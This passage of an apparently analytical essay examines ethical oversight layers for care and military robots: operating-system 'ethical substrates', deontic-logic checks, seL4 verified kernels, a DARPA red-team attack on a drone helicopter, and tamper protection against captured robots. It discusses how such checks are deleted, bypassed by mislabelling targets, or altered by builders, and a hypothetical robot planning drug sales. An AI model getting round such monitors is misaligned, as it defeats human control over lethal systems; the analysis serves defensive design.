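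One of the robots then looks after a historian with leukaemia, who has at most three months to live and whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot finds among his things a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is the right course here too and instructs the robot to follow it, which would mean selling the drug to recovering addicts in Illium's care.

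In the other story, NATO has fitted all its military robots with excellent ethical controls, but has installed the controls above the operating system. Terrorists steal one of the robots, remove the controls and use the robot for their own purposes.

These are quite different failures. Nobody attacks the hospital robot. Illium installs a module that seems harmless, and the module leads to a crime when it is combined with what the rest of the robot knows. To prevent that, an engineer has to check all the software together. The NATO robot's controls work perfectly until an enemy deletes them, so they need to be harder to delete. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present the two remedies as a package, but an engineer can have either one without the other:

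| Where the check runs | Checks each module alone | Checks all the software together |
|---|---|---|
| In an application module | Misses COLT's plan; easy to delete | Catches COLT's plan; easy to delete |
| In the operating system | Misses COLT's plan; harder to delete | Catches COLT's plan; harder to delete |

The hospital story is therefore mainly an argument about what the check should cover. It supports putting the check in the operating system only indirectly, because a check there can be made mandatory for every program, while an ordinary module covers only the programs that send it their plans.

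### The Ethical Substrate Requirement

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord contrast two futures. In Future 1, the operating system has only simple rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as firing a loaded gun pointed straight at someone, and COLT's plan breaks none of them. In Future 2, an ethical substrate must approve every action the robot plans, including those from modules installed later. Thieves can't remove this substrate.

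To bring about Future 2, they propose the Ethical Substrate Requirement: "Every robot operating system must include an ethical substrate". The substrate lies above the sensors and actuators and below all higher-level reasoning, including reasoning that has its own ethical controls. Ideally, it also certifies that adding, deleting or updating any of the robot's software modules respects a minimal set of ethical conditions. Security in ordinary operating systems, which applies to every application no matter who wrote it, partly inspired the idea.

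This is probably the best practical argument for a substrate. COLT's makers had neither the expertise nor a business reason to build general ethical reasoning into their product. Similarly, a company that sells an army a route planner shouldn't have to write its own version of the laws of war, and the army shouldn't want a different version from each supplier.

The simple rules of Future 1 would be even less useful on a battlefield than in a hospital. A nursing robot never needs to shoot anyone, so its operating system can forbid shooting outright. But a combat robot is armed to shoot people, so its operating system would have to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, which is much harder.

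### Local and global checks

To compare the two futures precisely, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe each module M by four pieces of information: the states it classifies as obligatory (M_OB), optional (M_OP) and forbidden (M_IM), and a knowledge base of its information and abilities (KB_M). The module can work in any way internally, whether it uses a neural network or chooses at random. The robot also has its own knowledge base and, in Future 2, its own lists of duties and prohibitions.

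In Future 1, a theorem prover takes one module at a time, pools its information with the robot's knowledge, and looks for a contradiction:

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ ⊥

The symbol ∪ pools the statements, and "⊢ ⊥" means that a contradiction follows from them. This check is local and does not use the robot's own prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the 2006 proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues used this approach, so the chapter partly criticizes their own laboratory's earlier work.

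The global check in Future 2 pools everything:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ (the same four items for every module) ⊢ ⊥

A contradiction here is a sign that some duty leads to a forbidden act, given everything the robot and its modules know.

### The worked example

Their example is a small version of the hospital story. COLT gives the robot a duty of care, and GEN, a general information-gathering module, supplies facts about the patient.

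| Premise | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ob(take-care-of-needs) | The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs | COLT |
| needs-money | The patient needs money | GEN |
| not other-legal-activity | The robot has no legal way to get money | GEN |
| (take-care-of-needs and needs-money) → give-money | Taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money | Robot |
| give-money → have-money | To give money, the robot must have it | Robot |
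| have-money → (sell-drug or other-legal-activity) | It can get money only by selling drugs or by some legal activity | Robot |
| sell-drug → illegal-act | Selling drugs is illegal | Robot |
| Ob(not illegal-act) | Illegal acts are forbidden | Robot's designers |

Both modules pass the local check. COLT has a duty to take care of the patient but no information that the patient needs money, so its reasoning stops at the first step. GEN has the facts about money but no duties. Adding the designers' prohibition to the local check wouldn't help, because each module would still have only half of what the prover needs.

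The global check puts the two halves together:

1. The patient needs money, so taking care of the patient's needs means giving money.
2. Giving money requires having it.
3. The robot has no legal way to get money, so having it requires selling drugs.
4. Selling drugs is an illegal act. So if the robot takes care of the patient's needs, it commits an illegal act.
5. Taking care of the patient's needs is obligatory, so the illegal act is obligatory.
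6. The illegal act is also forbidden. No act can be both, so the premises contradict each other.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the example in SNARK, an existing theorem prover, which found the contradiction. They have also published the code.

### Two corrections to the logic

Step 6 relies on the theorem that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain it incorrectly, saying that the negation of an obligatory act is optional instead of forbidden. If someone programmed this version, not-p would be optional whenever p was obligatory. But if not-p is optional, it isn't forbidden, so p can't be obligatory. Every module with a duty would therefore produce a contradiction, and the substrate would reject it.

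Step 5 uses a rule that makes q obligatory if p is, which the paper describes as applying when p "causes" q. But the rule holds only when "p implies q" is a theorem, not merely true. Suppose a robot ought to evacuate a wounded soldier but doesn't. In classical logic, "if the robot evacuates the soldier, it burns down the village" is then true because its first half is false. If the implication only had to be true, the robot would have a duty to burn down the village.

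"The patient needs money" is not a theorem of logic. The derivation works only if the program treats everything in the knowledge bases as an axiom. An axiom follows from anything, so "if the robot takes care of the patient's needs, the patient needs money" becomes a theorem. Since the robot has a duty to take care of those needs, the same rule then makes it obligatory that the patient needs money. A robot medic with a duty to treat a Marine's broken leg could likewise derive that the leg ought to be broken.

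Those conclusions are silly but mostly harmless. A worse problem arises if a robot's log records that another unit shelled a clinic yesterday. Shelling clinics is forbidden, but treating the log entry as an axiom also makes the shelling obligatory, which is a contradiction. If the substrate rejected any module whose installation left a contradiction, it would then reject every module, and the robot could not install any new software.

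The printed premises list take-care-of-needs as a plain fact in the robot's knowledge base, in addition to COLT's duty. (The table above leaves it out.) If the program treats this fact as an axiom, the illegal act becomes an axiom too, and the contradiction follows even without COLT's duty, so the example would no longer show a conflict between two modules.

A simpler way to run the check is to assume that the robot does everything it ought to do and nothing forbidden, then have the prover look for a contradiction between that assumption and the facts. In the example, the prover would combine "take-care-of-needs" and "not illegal-act", as plain statements, with the other premises. This finds the same conflict without deriving any duties about the patient's poverty. Adding dates solves the problem of the shelled clinic, since "no illegal acts from now on" is consistent with an illegal act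 yesterday.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call standard deontic logic problematic and use it only as a first approximation. They mention Chisholm's paradox, which arises when one duty depends on someone having broken another. For example, a unit ought to spare a clinic, and it ought to be that if it spares the clinic, its medics stay with the convoy. If it hits the clinic, its medics ought to leave the convoy and help. If the unit then hits the clinic, standard deontic logic implies both that the medics ought to stay and that they ought to leave. Soldiers need rules that apply after a duty has been broken, since the law contains many requirements for what people must do once something has gone wrong. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) notes that such contradictions are well known, and the laboratory's full systems use a situation-dependent "ought" that is meant to avoid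 them.

### A constructed military example

The chapter contains no worked military example, so this one is invented. An armed robot escorts a convoy. A contractor's module, CONVOY, gives it the duty to stop attacks on the convoy, and a second module, SCOUT, gathers information. A mortar opens fire.

| Premise | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ob(stop-mortar) | The robot ought to stop the mortar | CONVOY |
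| mortar-beside-clinic | The mortar is next to a working clinic | SCOUT |
| not other-means | Nothing but a rocket can stop it | SCOUT |
| stop-mortar → (fire-rocket or other-means) | Stopping the mortar takes a rocket or some other means | Robot |
| (fire-rocket and mortar-beside-clinic) → damage-clinic | A rocket fired at a mortar next to a clinic damages the clinic | Robot |
| Ob(not damage-clinic) | The rules of engagement forbid damaging a clinic | Robot's commander |

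CONVOY passes the local check because it has no information about clinics, and SCOUT passes because it has no duties. Together, the premises imply that the robot can stop the mortar only by damaging the clinic, so the global check finds a contradiction and the substrate blocks the rocket. People in the convoy may die as a result.

The substrate also has to repeat the check whenever the robot learns something relevant, probably many times a minute in combat. In the example, neither module contained anything about a mortar or a clinic when the Army installed it, so even a global check at installation would have passed both. Such a check would also have passed COLT, which Illium installed before the robot had met the patient. A stricter test at installation could reject any duty that would conflict with a prohibition under some possible set of facts, but almost every useful duty would fail it,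 because a mortar could always be next to a clinic.

Even a global check covers only one robot. Two robots could each pass it and still do something forbidden together, for example if one blocks the only road out of a village while the other sets fire to a fuel dump inside it. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) applies a similar method to a pair of hospital robots, one responsible for life support and the other for pain medication. The prover combines an ethical code for both robots with the assumption that the desired outcome fails, and if this leads to a contradiction, the code guarantees the outcome. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) reports a successful proof of this kind. The method translates the duties into a description logic, a restricted language in which such searches always end. That would suit a check that has to run constantly. But somebody must have all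 the robots' rules in one place, which is unlikely when allies fight together.

### Vetting and repairing modules

If a new module causes a contradiction, the substrate can block its installation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest repairing the conflict, since the fault may be in an older module that was safe until the new one was added. The substrate would first isolate a minimal set of premises that contradict each other, then find the fewest additions, deletions or other changes that make the premises consistent. Researchers have used this method on inconsistent databases. The substrate would then apply the changes to the software of the affected modules.

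Counting changes is a poor way to choose a repair. In the hospital example, all eight premises are necessary for the contradiction, so deleting any one of them removes it. These eight repairs are equally small, but one deletes COLT's duty, another the ban on illegal acts, another the fact that selling drugs is illegal, and another the fact that the patient needs money. In the convoy example, the substrate could remove the conflict by deleting the clinic's location and then allow the rocket.

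A designer could lock the prohibitions and the facts so that a repair can change only the modules' duties. But the smallest repair would then delete the nursing robot's duty to care for its patient. A sensible person would instead limit that duty to care by lawful means, and choosing the repair with the fewest changes doesn't produce that answer.

Applying the repair to a module is easy if the module is a list of rules but much harder if it is a neural network, because retraining it to drop one duty may change other behaviour, and someone would have to retest the whole module. It would usually be safer to leave the module unchanged and block the plans that conflict.

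Constant false alarms are also a danger. In the 2021 work on the old hospital, Bringsjord and colleagues accept that inconsistency is "a virtual guarantee" when several machines report what they sense. The faulty drone's self-contradictory report would have tripped the global check even though no duty or prohibition was involved. Soldiers would soon switch off a robot that froze every time two sensors disagreed. So a usable substrate has to separate contradictions that involve a prohibition from ordinary disagreements about facts, and handle the factual ones differently.

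### Whether modules describe themselves truthfully

The scheme depends on the four pieces of information that come with each module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say these may come ready-made, or a program may be able to construct them. They cite well-known results showing that formal logic can represent any computer program. But a logical description of a program's steps is very different from a short list of its duties. No algorithm can work out in general what an arbitrary program will eventually do, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, so in practice the supplier would probably write the list.

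A supplier's description of its module can be wrong even when the supplier isn't lying. COLT's makers could truthfully have declared a duty to take care of patients' needs, but they couldn't have listed selling methamphetamine, because the module learned this from a television drama after they had sold it. Or suppose a learned targeting module comes with the duty "engage enemy vehicles", but it has learned to classify every pickup truck with people in the back as an enemy vehicle. It would attack farm workers riding in a pickup, even though its description is honest and contradicts nothing.

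The substrate's other function is to approve each action. This is meant to catch such cases whatever the module has declared, but it works only if the substrate can recognise what the action is.

### From motor commands to moral descriptions

The Ethical Substrate Requirement puts the substrate just above the sensors and actuators. At that level, a firing order is little more than turning speeds and a trigger signal, as it is on Wingman. A prohibition on damage-clinic has no effect unless some program works out that "turn 12 degrees left, raise 3 degrees, fire" would damage a clinic.

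*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner depends on this kind of translation. Putting the reasoner deeper in the system doesn't improve the translation and can make things worse, because the software that recognises people and buildings usually runs in the layers above.

The designers could let the substrate rely on the other modules' recognition software, but then a faulty or malicious module could get an attack approved by labelling a clinic as a barracks. The substrate would protect only against modules that label things correctly. If the designers instead gave the substrate its own recognition software, it would become a large program with its own errors, and would probably include a neural network that nobody can fully verify. This would undermine a hope expressed in the chapter, that engineers will one day prove the substrate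 correct, as they have done for a small kernel.

As a compromise, the substrate could independently work out only the facts that are easy to compute. From the robot's position, the gun's direction and a map of protected sites, a short program can determine whether the line of fire crosses a hospital. This would stop a mislabelled attack on any building on the map, but it would not protect a soldier with his hands up.

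Some forbidden acts don't look like attacks at this level. If a robot points a laser at a building so that an aircraft can bomb it, the robot's own actuators only turn a mount and switch on a light. Selling drugs likewise consists of picking things up, heating them and handing them over. To catch such acts, the substrate needs the plan that the movements belong to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do want the substrate to vet plans as well as actions, but it gets the plan from a higher-level module, so it again depends on that module to report it accurately.

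Theorem provers are also far too slow to check every motor adjustment, so the substrate could instead approve a plan once and give a low-level lock physical limits to enforce. Suppose a clinic lies between 40 and 55 degrees on the robot's compass and the target, a mortar, is at 70. The approval might allow one rocket, between 68 and 72 degrees, within the next three seconds, and the lock would block any trigger signal outside those limits. This would prevent a module from getting approval for the mortar and firing at the clinic, but the module could still get approval to fire at something at 70 degrees that it had misidentified as a mortar.

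### Replacing the operating system

In Future 2, the thieves who take the NATO robot can't strip out its ethical controls because these are part of the operating system. This seems like the simpler argument, but it holds only if the thieves can't replace the operating system. Terrorists with a workshop and plenty of money may be able to wipe the robot's computer and install a version of Linux without an ethical substrate.

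Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare a robot's ethical controls to a car's speed limiter. Owners can find instructions online for disabling the limiter, even though it is usually in firmware. The problem, they say, is that the car still drives perfectly well afterwards. A robot that stopped working when someone removed its ethical controls would deter a thief, but putting the controls in a lower layer doesn't guarantee that the robot would stop.

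Building the module into the operating system helps somewhat. Deleting an application may take a minute, while replacing the operating system requires drivers that match the firmware of the gun mount and the sensors, and those could take weeks to write. That might be enough to stop a militia that captures a robot during a battle, but it is less likely to stop a thief who unbolts the gun, or a government.

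The laboratory's other publications go further. Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce a definition from the 2014 paper on the vengeful robot in which the robotic substrate "could neither be removed nor modified", but this is stipulated without a mechanism. In the gun-lockout paper, Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that hackers could discard the AI in a weapon. They reply that machine ethics can go down to "an immutable hardware level", though they add that the challenge is very real and needs a longer discussion. They thus largely concede that the operating system isn't deep enough by itself, and their argument then depends on whether hardware can protect the software above it.

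Owners pose a different problem from thieves because they may drop the ethical controls to save money, as happens in the hospital story before COLT arrives. A substrate makes it harder for a hospital's IT department to remove the controls, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling a cheaper operating system without them, or an army from ordering one.

### The system they could build

The military system that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe in the same chapter doesn't meet their requirement, as they acknowledge. They added the four-layer ethical stack to DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), a robot control platform. DIARC uses the stack only when a situation seems ethically charged, so the stack doesn't check actions in other situations. It doesn't check changes to the robot's software either. They consider this satisfactory for military purposes in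 the near term, until someone gives them engineering control of the operating system.

They had no such access to any healthcare or military robot, and warned that even good high-level modules "will have little power if they are simply disengaged". They deserve credit for admitting the lack of access, but it left the case for the substrate in 2015 resting on two stories and an example with eight premises. Lack of access only partly explains this, because ROS and Linux are open to everyone. A university laboratory could get better evidence than another story by building a substrate into the operating system of one of its own robots and measuring how much it slowed the robot down, how many false alarms it raised and how long a student took to remove it.

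### Later versions and replies

The RAIR Lab, the Rensselaer group to which both men belong, took the idea beyond the stories of 2015. Its publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes a 2018 chapter, "Ethical Operating Systems", which the two wrote with Atriya Sen, Jean-Claude Paquin and Kevin O'Neill. In *Programming systems*, the book's editors, De Mol and Primiero (2018), say the chapter connects the laboratory's ethical logics to proof-based verification at the operating-system level and includes an implementation meant to show that this is feasible in a self-driving system. The work leaves the military questions open, because a self-driving car can treat hitting any person as something to avoid, whereas a combat robot has to decide which people it may attack.

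By 2021, the claim had become stronger. Bringsjord and colleagues describe two options: safeguards above the operating system that restrict only "obviously" dangerous capabilities, or a substrate with which all the robot's code must comply. They say only the substrate can guarantee that the chosen ethical code stays in force. But they compare a weak check in a high layer with a thorough check in a low one, and a thorough check in a high layer would also have caught COLT's plan.

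*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes roughly that alternative. Its ethical reasoner is an upper layer that assesses the actions the planner suggests, or at least the most critical ones, before the robot carries them out. The reasoner has access to the same data as the planner, so it receives "fire a rocket at the mortar beside the clinic" rather than a string of motor commands. That avoids most of the translation problem. The design doesn't stop someone from deleting the reasoner, but it isn't meant to.

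The most direct reply comes from Louise Dennis, who helped to verify the consequence engine. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) sets out her view alongside Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's. She agrees with them that in some environments ethical reasoning must rigorously inform every decision. But she thinks other systems may need only a governor module with transparent rules, and she regards the choice as partly an engineering question. On that view, a governor might be enough for a small munition that is permitted to attack only radar stations in open desert, while the case for a substrate is stronger for a robot that patrols a town.

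Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report no serious misgivings about their approach, but in the same paper they worry that a robot with an ethical substrate might still lose to a more powerful or more intelligent unethical machine. They tentatively propose building ethical machines that are superior in both respects and can act as "guardians" of humanity. This goes far beyond checking whether a robot may fire its gun, and it would make any mistake in the substrate far more dangerous.

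Dennis also points out that the ethical knowledge in a system can be wrong even when its reasoning is correct. Her example is a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect and has to turn on the lights so that a family can escape at night. If the engineers have classified using electricity as a harm, and the system counts that harm as intended, the doctrine forbids turning on the lights and the family has to escape in the dark.

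An engineer can correct a mistake in an ordinary module overnight, but a mistake in a substrate that nobody can modify stays until someone replaces the hardware. A military substrate must also hold the rules of engagement in a part that authorised people can change. An attacker who can pass as one of those people can change the rules without removing the substrate.

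## Protecting the module from removal and verifying its code

The idea of a check that no program can avoid is much older than the ethical substrate. Around 1970 the US Air Force had computers holding secrets that only some of their users were allowed to read. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which would check every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or device. *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a chapter of the Defense Department's later "Orange Book" on secure computers, calls the reference monitor essential to any machine that holds secrets at several levels of classification.

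The federal standard that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces requires a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A designer can hold an ethical reasoning module to the same conditions.

"Always invoked" means that every route from the robot's software to its weapon passes through the module. On Wingman, this would prevent the targeting software or a maintenance tool from sending orders directly to the gun mount. The designer also has to list everything that can hurt someone, including the vehicle's movement, since a heavy vehicle can kill a person by hitting them.

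"Tamperproof" means that neither another program nor a person with physical access to the robot can change the module's code, rules or memory. Software can block other programs, but preventing physical tampering requires hardware.

Most ethical modules are far too large to meet the size condition. Arkin's table of acceptable harm would fit in a short program, but a theorem prover or the neural network that distinguishes soldiers from farmers wouldn't. The practical solution is to apply the condition only to the low-level lock that prevents firing without a fresh approval. Engineers can make this lock small enough to verify, but the program that grants or denies approval will usually remain too large.

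### A kernel with a mathematical proof

The strongest available foundation for such a lock is seL4, the security-focused kernel that Studer and colleagues placed beneath the ROS software on a robotic vehicle. Linux runs its device drivers, file systems and networking inside the kernel, where a fault in one can compromise everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves nearly all of these services to ordinary programs and isolates those programs from one another. Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems contain thousands of faults in their tens of millions of lines of code. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

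seL4 controls access with "capabilities". A capability is a token, stored by the kernel, that identifies one object and what the holder may do with it. If engineers give the lock the only capability for sending messages to the gun's driver, no other program can send the driver anything, however badly it misbehaves.

In July 2009 the seL4 team finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires and nothing more. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C at the time. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered. Heiser puts the work at 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines.

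Later proofs cover security. The most useful one for an ethical module proves integrity, meaning that no program can modify data unless the system's access policy allows it to. A related proof shows that no program can gain more access over time than the policy gives it. For some processors, the proofs extend to the machine code that runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

All of this depends on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones, and the foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds that the system must be set up correctly. The right-hand column applies these assumptions to an armed robot.

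| Assumption | Consequence for an armed robot |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it | The guarantee may not survive capture |
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct | People have to review these lines by hand |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a proper initial state | Something else must ensure that the robot starts the right kernel |
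| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty camera or network card could overwrite the kernel |
| Engineers have set up the permissions properly | If they give the targeting program access to the gun by mistake, the kernel will allow it |

The record so far supports the proof. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. It has found small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out. For example, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a possible crash in an operation that manages the processor's cache, and cache management is one of the proof's assumptions. The next release fixed more flaws outside the proofs, and in *seL4 News* the foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them.

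### Attacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach on real aircraft. In 2013 it hired professional hackers, known as a red team, to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

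The programme's engineers started with a small quadcopter. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. The quadcopter had one computer for flying and another for its mission, including its camera and radio links. On the mission computer, seL4 confined the camera software to its own compartment, and commands could reach the flight computer only through a small component that checked whether they came from the ground station. An ethical module's lock would similarly sit between the targeting software and the gun.

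Boeing's engineers then did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved its existing mission software onto seL4 without rewriting it, then split it into compartments and rewrote the most critical ones. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have weaknesses. The red team had six weeks and access to all the code and documents, but failed to get in. The programme then gave the team full control of the camera compartment, and they couldn't get any further.

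The red team tried again during a flight with people on board, and the helicopter flew on safely. Klein and colleagues date this flight to February 2017 and mention one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. DARPA agrees on the result but dates the demonstration to 2016 and describes two test pilots. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

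These trials are good evidence that a lock can be always invoked and tamperproof against attacks through software. The quadcopter's design didn't address radio jamming, and the attackers didn't take the helicopter apart. DARPA goes too far when it suggests that a proof of correct behaviour means nobody can hack the software. Klein and colleagues are more careful and point out that their tools don't yet prove the security of the whole system.

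A module's designer should worry most about the camera compartment. An attacker who controlled it couldn't alter the helicopter's other software but could still send it false data, so the mission software checked whatever the camera sent. An ethical module gets most of its facts from this kind of software, which the helicopter's engineers trusted least. A robot can compare a camera-based position with readings from other instruments, but it has far fewer ways to check whether the man in the picture is holding a rifle.

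### The move towards armed drones

In June 2025 the US Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, for a project on DARPA's verification tools. Each project in the programme has about 24 months, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The aims include better security and faster approval, since testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. The announcement doesn't mention checking whether attacks are lawful.

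A team at the aerospace company Collins is closer to having a place for an ethical module. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, describes running the company's unmodified software for groups of cooperating drones on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission on real computing hardware. It needed several processor cores, but seL4's support for them was unfinished, so two of its applications ran in the simulator instead. The planned additions include a "behavior monitor" outside the drone's mission software. An ethical module would go in about the same place, although Collins presents the monitor as a cybersecurity feature.

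Army ground robots are at a similar stage. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the contractor Trusted Science and Technology reports working prototypes of ROS 2 on seL4, one with a cut-down Linux and one without Linux.

In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original seL4 verification, completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. It also proved the correctness of a version of seL4 that can reserve processor time for critical programs, though so far only on RISC-V, another processor design. Without reserved time, a faulty route planner could leave an ethical module too little time to produce a verdict.

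Verification is also getting easier. Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argues in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt, and a group at Kansas State University is building AI agents that write and verify components for seL4. The 2009 figure of 11 person-years is therefore a poor guide to the effort a similar proof would take now.

### Proving that the check runs and proving that it is right

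An engineer can write "the gun never fires without a valid approval" as a precise property of a program:

fire(t) → there is an approval *a* such that t − 3 s ≤ issued(a) ≤ t and bearing(t) is within limits(a)

The rule is that the gun can fire only if the module issued an approval within the previous three seconds and the gun is pointing within the limits of that approval. Every term in the rule is a number or record that the robot can store. The engineer can prove that the lock follows the rule, then use seL4's isolation to show that nothing else can access the gun. The proof doesn't depend on how the targeting software works.

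The corresponding rule for the verdict would be:

approve(a) → lawful(attack(a))

The robot's memory has no variable for "lawful", so a programmer has to replace the word with conditions such as "the classifier did not label the target as surrendering". A proof can then establish only that the module follows those conditions. More generally, Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

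Arkin's governor contains an example of each kind of error. Trying to prove his team's first listing correct against its written description would have exposed the missing condition on the weapon search, because the proof would have failed. But a program that exactly copied the table of acceptable harm, including its unlimited allowance at the highest level of necessity, could be proved correct, because the table was the specification.

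The quadcopter's gatekeeper had a simpler task than an ethical module does. It used arithmetic to check a cryptographic code and decide whether a command came from the ground station. An ethical module has to judge whether harm is excessive, which arithmetic can't settle.

Heiser estimates that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At the 2009 rate, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years. Splitting it into ten independent parts would reduce that to 110, but the parts of a legal judgment are rarely independent, since the acceptable harm depends on the target and the available weapons. AI may greatly reduce the work of producing the proofs, but someone still has to decide what they should prove.

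Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that a whole system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven. For example, the nursing robot's empathy and information-gathering modules could each have been proven correct and still, together, have led it to sell drugs.

### A machine that overrules fighter pilots

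American fighter jets already carry software that overrides the pilot to save lives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. It is meant for pilots who pass out under heavy acceleration, become disoriented or get absorbed in a task while the aircraft is heading for the ground.

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery at that moment. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. It intervenes only when waiting any longer would make the recovery unsafe. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override a recovery or switch the system off.

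By the early 2020s the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving ten F-16s and eleven pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a supersonic dive. Its designers had put their requirements in an unusual order: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then avoid the ground. Pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying.

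The comparison supports the idea that combat aircrews will accept an automatic veto if it is rarely wrong. But Auto GCAS protects against one measurable event, a collision with the ground, whereas an ethical module must deal with enemies who may disguise themselves or move into a school. Engineers can also replay the flight data after each recovery and work out whether the aircraft would have crashed. If an ethical module blocks an attack on a truck that then drives away, nobody may ever find out who was in it.

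Pilots also almost always want to avoid the crash that the system is designed to prevent, and are likely to die if they override it wrongly. A commander who wrongly overrides an ethical module puts someone else's life at risk, and may gain a military advantage by doing so. The good record of the pilot's override is therefore weak evidence about how commanders would use theirs.

### When the enemy has the robot

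seL4 can't protect a robot from someone who has it on a workbench. At the 2026 summit, Nathan Studer of the engineering company DornerWorks demonstrated seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a reconnaissance robot light enough to throw into a building. The seL4 Foundation's abstracts describe it as vulnerable to being "commandeered, carried off, and dissected", and his modifications were meant to harden the controls and make it harder to extract sensitive data.

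Hardware can extend the protection. A hardware root of trust is a small circuit or block of permanent code that holds a key and checks the digital signature on the first program the robot loads. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the kernel, the module and its rules. If someone has changed any of them, the signature doesn't match and the robot doesn't start. The hardware can also send headquarters a signed record of the software the robot has loaded (remote attestation), so that headquarters can refuse to give an altered robot a mission.

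The gun mount can have its own key and accept only approvals signed by the module's security chip. If a thief removed the module, the gun would not fire. This addresses the weakness that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord saw in car speed limiters, but it works only while the gun stays in that mount, because someone with enough time can build a new mount around the barrel.

These protections make ordinary repairs harder. With signed software, someone holding the right key would have to approve every new version, even a gun driver rewritten to match new firmware. That approval might be needed in a hurry and far from the factory. Some security chips erase their keys if they detect that someone has opened the case. An explosion could trigger the same response and disable the robot's weapon when its own side needs it.

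The US Defense Department requires anti-tamper measures on many weapons, mainly to protect technology that gives American forces an advantage. The measures are meant to stop or slow an enemy who tries to copy the technology, develop countermeasures or alter the system after a weapon is lost or exported. A robot's target-recognition software would probably qualify for this protection, but a rule against shooting medics might not, because anyone can read it in the Geneva Conventions. An army that wanted to protect the ethics module whether or not it contained sensitive technology would have to require that separately.

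Secrecy matters for one part of the module, the map it may hold of hospitals and shelters. The map may include some whose locations aren't public, and an enemy could use it to harm civilians. The robot should therefore encrypt the map and carry only the part needed for the mission.

Armies reuse captured drones. In December 2011, Iran obtained an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone largely intact. Iran later displayed aircraft with a very similar shape, and in 2018 Israel shot down a drone that Israeli officials described as a copy. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have repaired and flown captured drones, many of them cheap commercial models.

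No publicly known case involves a weapon with an ethical reasoning module, so these captures give only indirect evidence. A lock that disabled the robot might well have prevented some of the quick reuse in Ukraine, where troops want drones they can use within days. It would have made little difference to a country that copies an airframe and writes its own software. Dehnel-Wild's general standard for security, that an attack should take so many resources that the enemy puts its effort elsewhere, is also sensible for captured robots.

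### One changed line of code

Tamper protection is aimed at outsiders, but the people who build a robot can change it too. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much a builder would have to change. They used two 60-centimetre-tall humanoid robots in a small arena with two marked spots that served as buttons. One robot played a human who didn't know which button would bring a reward and which a penalty. The other robot knew, and they had given it a version of the Ethical Layer from their earlier experiments.

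The Ethical Layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where each action would leave the "human" and the robot, assuming that the human would follow the robot's advice. The three experiments differed only in how the robot valued those outcomes:

| Version | "Human" heading for the right button | "Human" heading for the wrong button |
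|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Doesn't interfere | Waves its arms to point out the right one |
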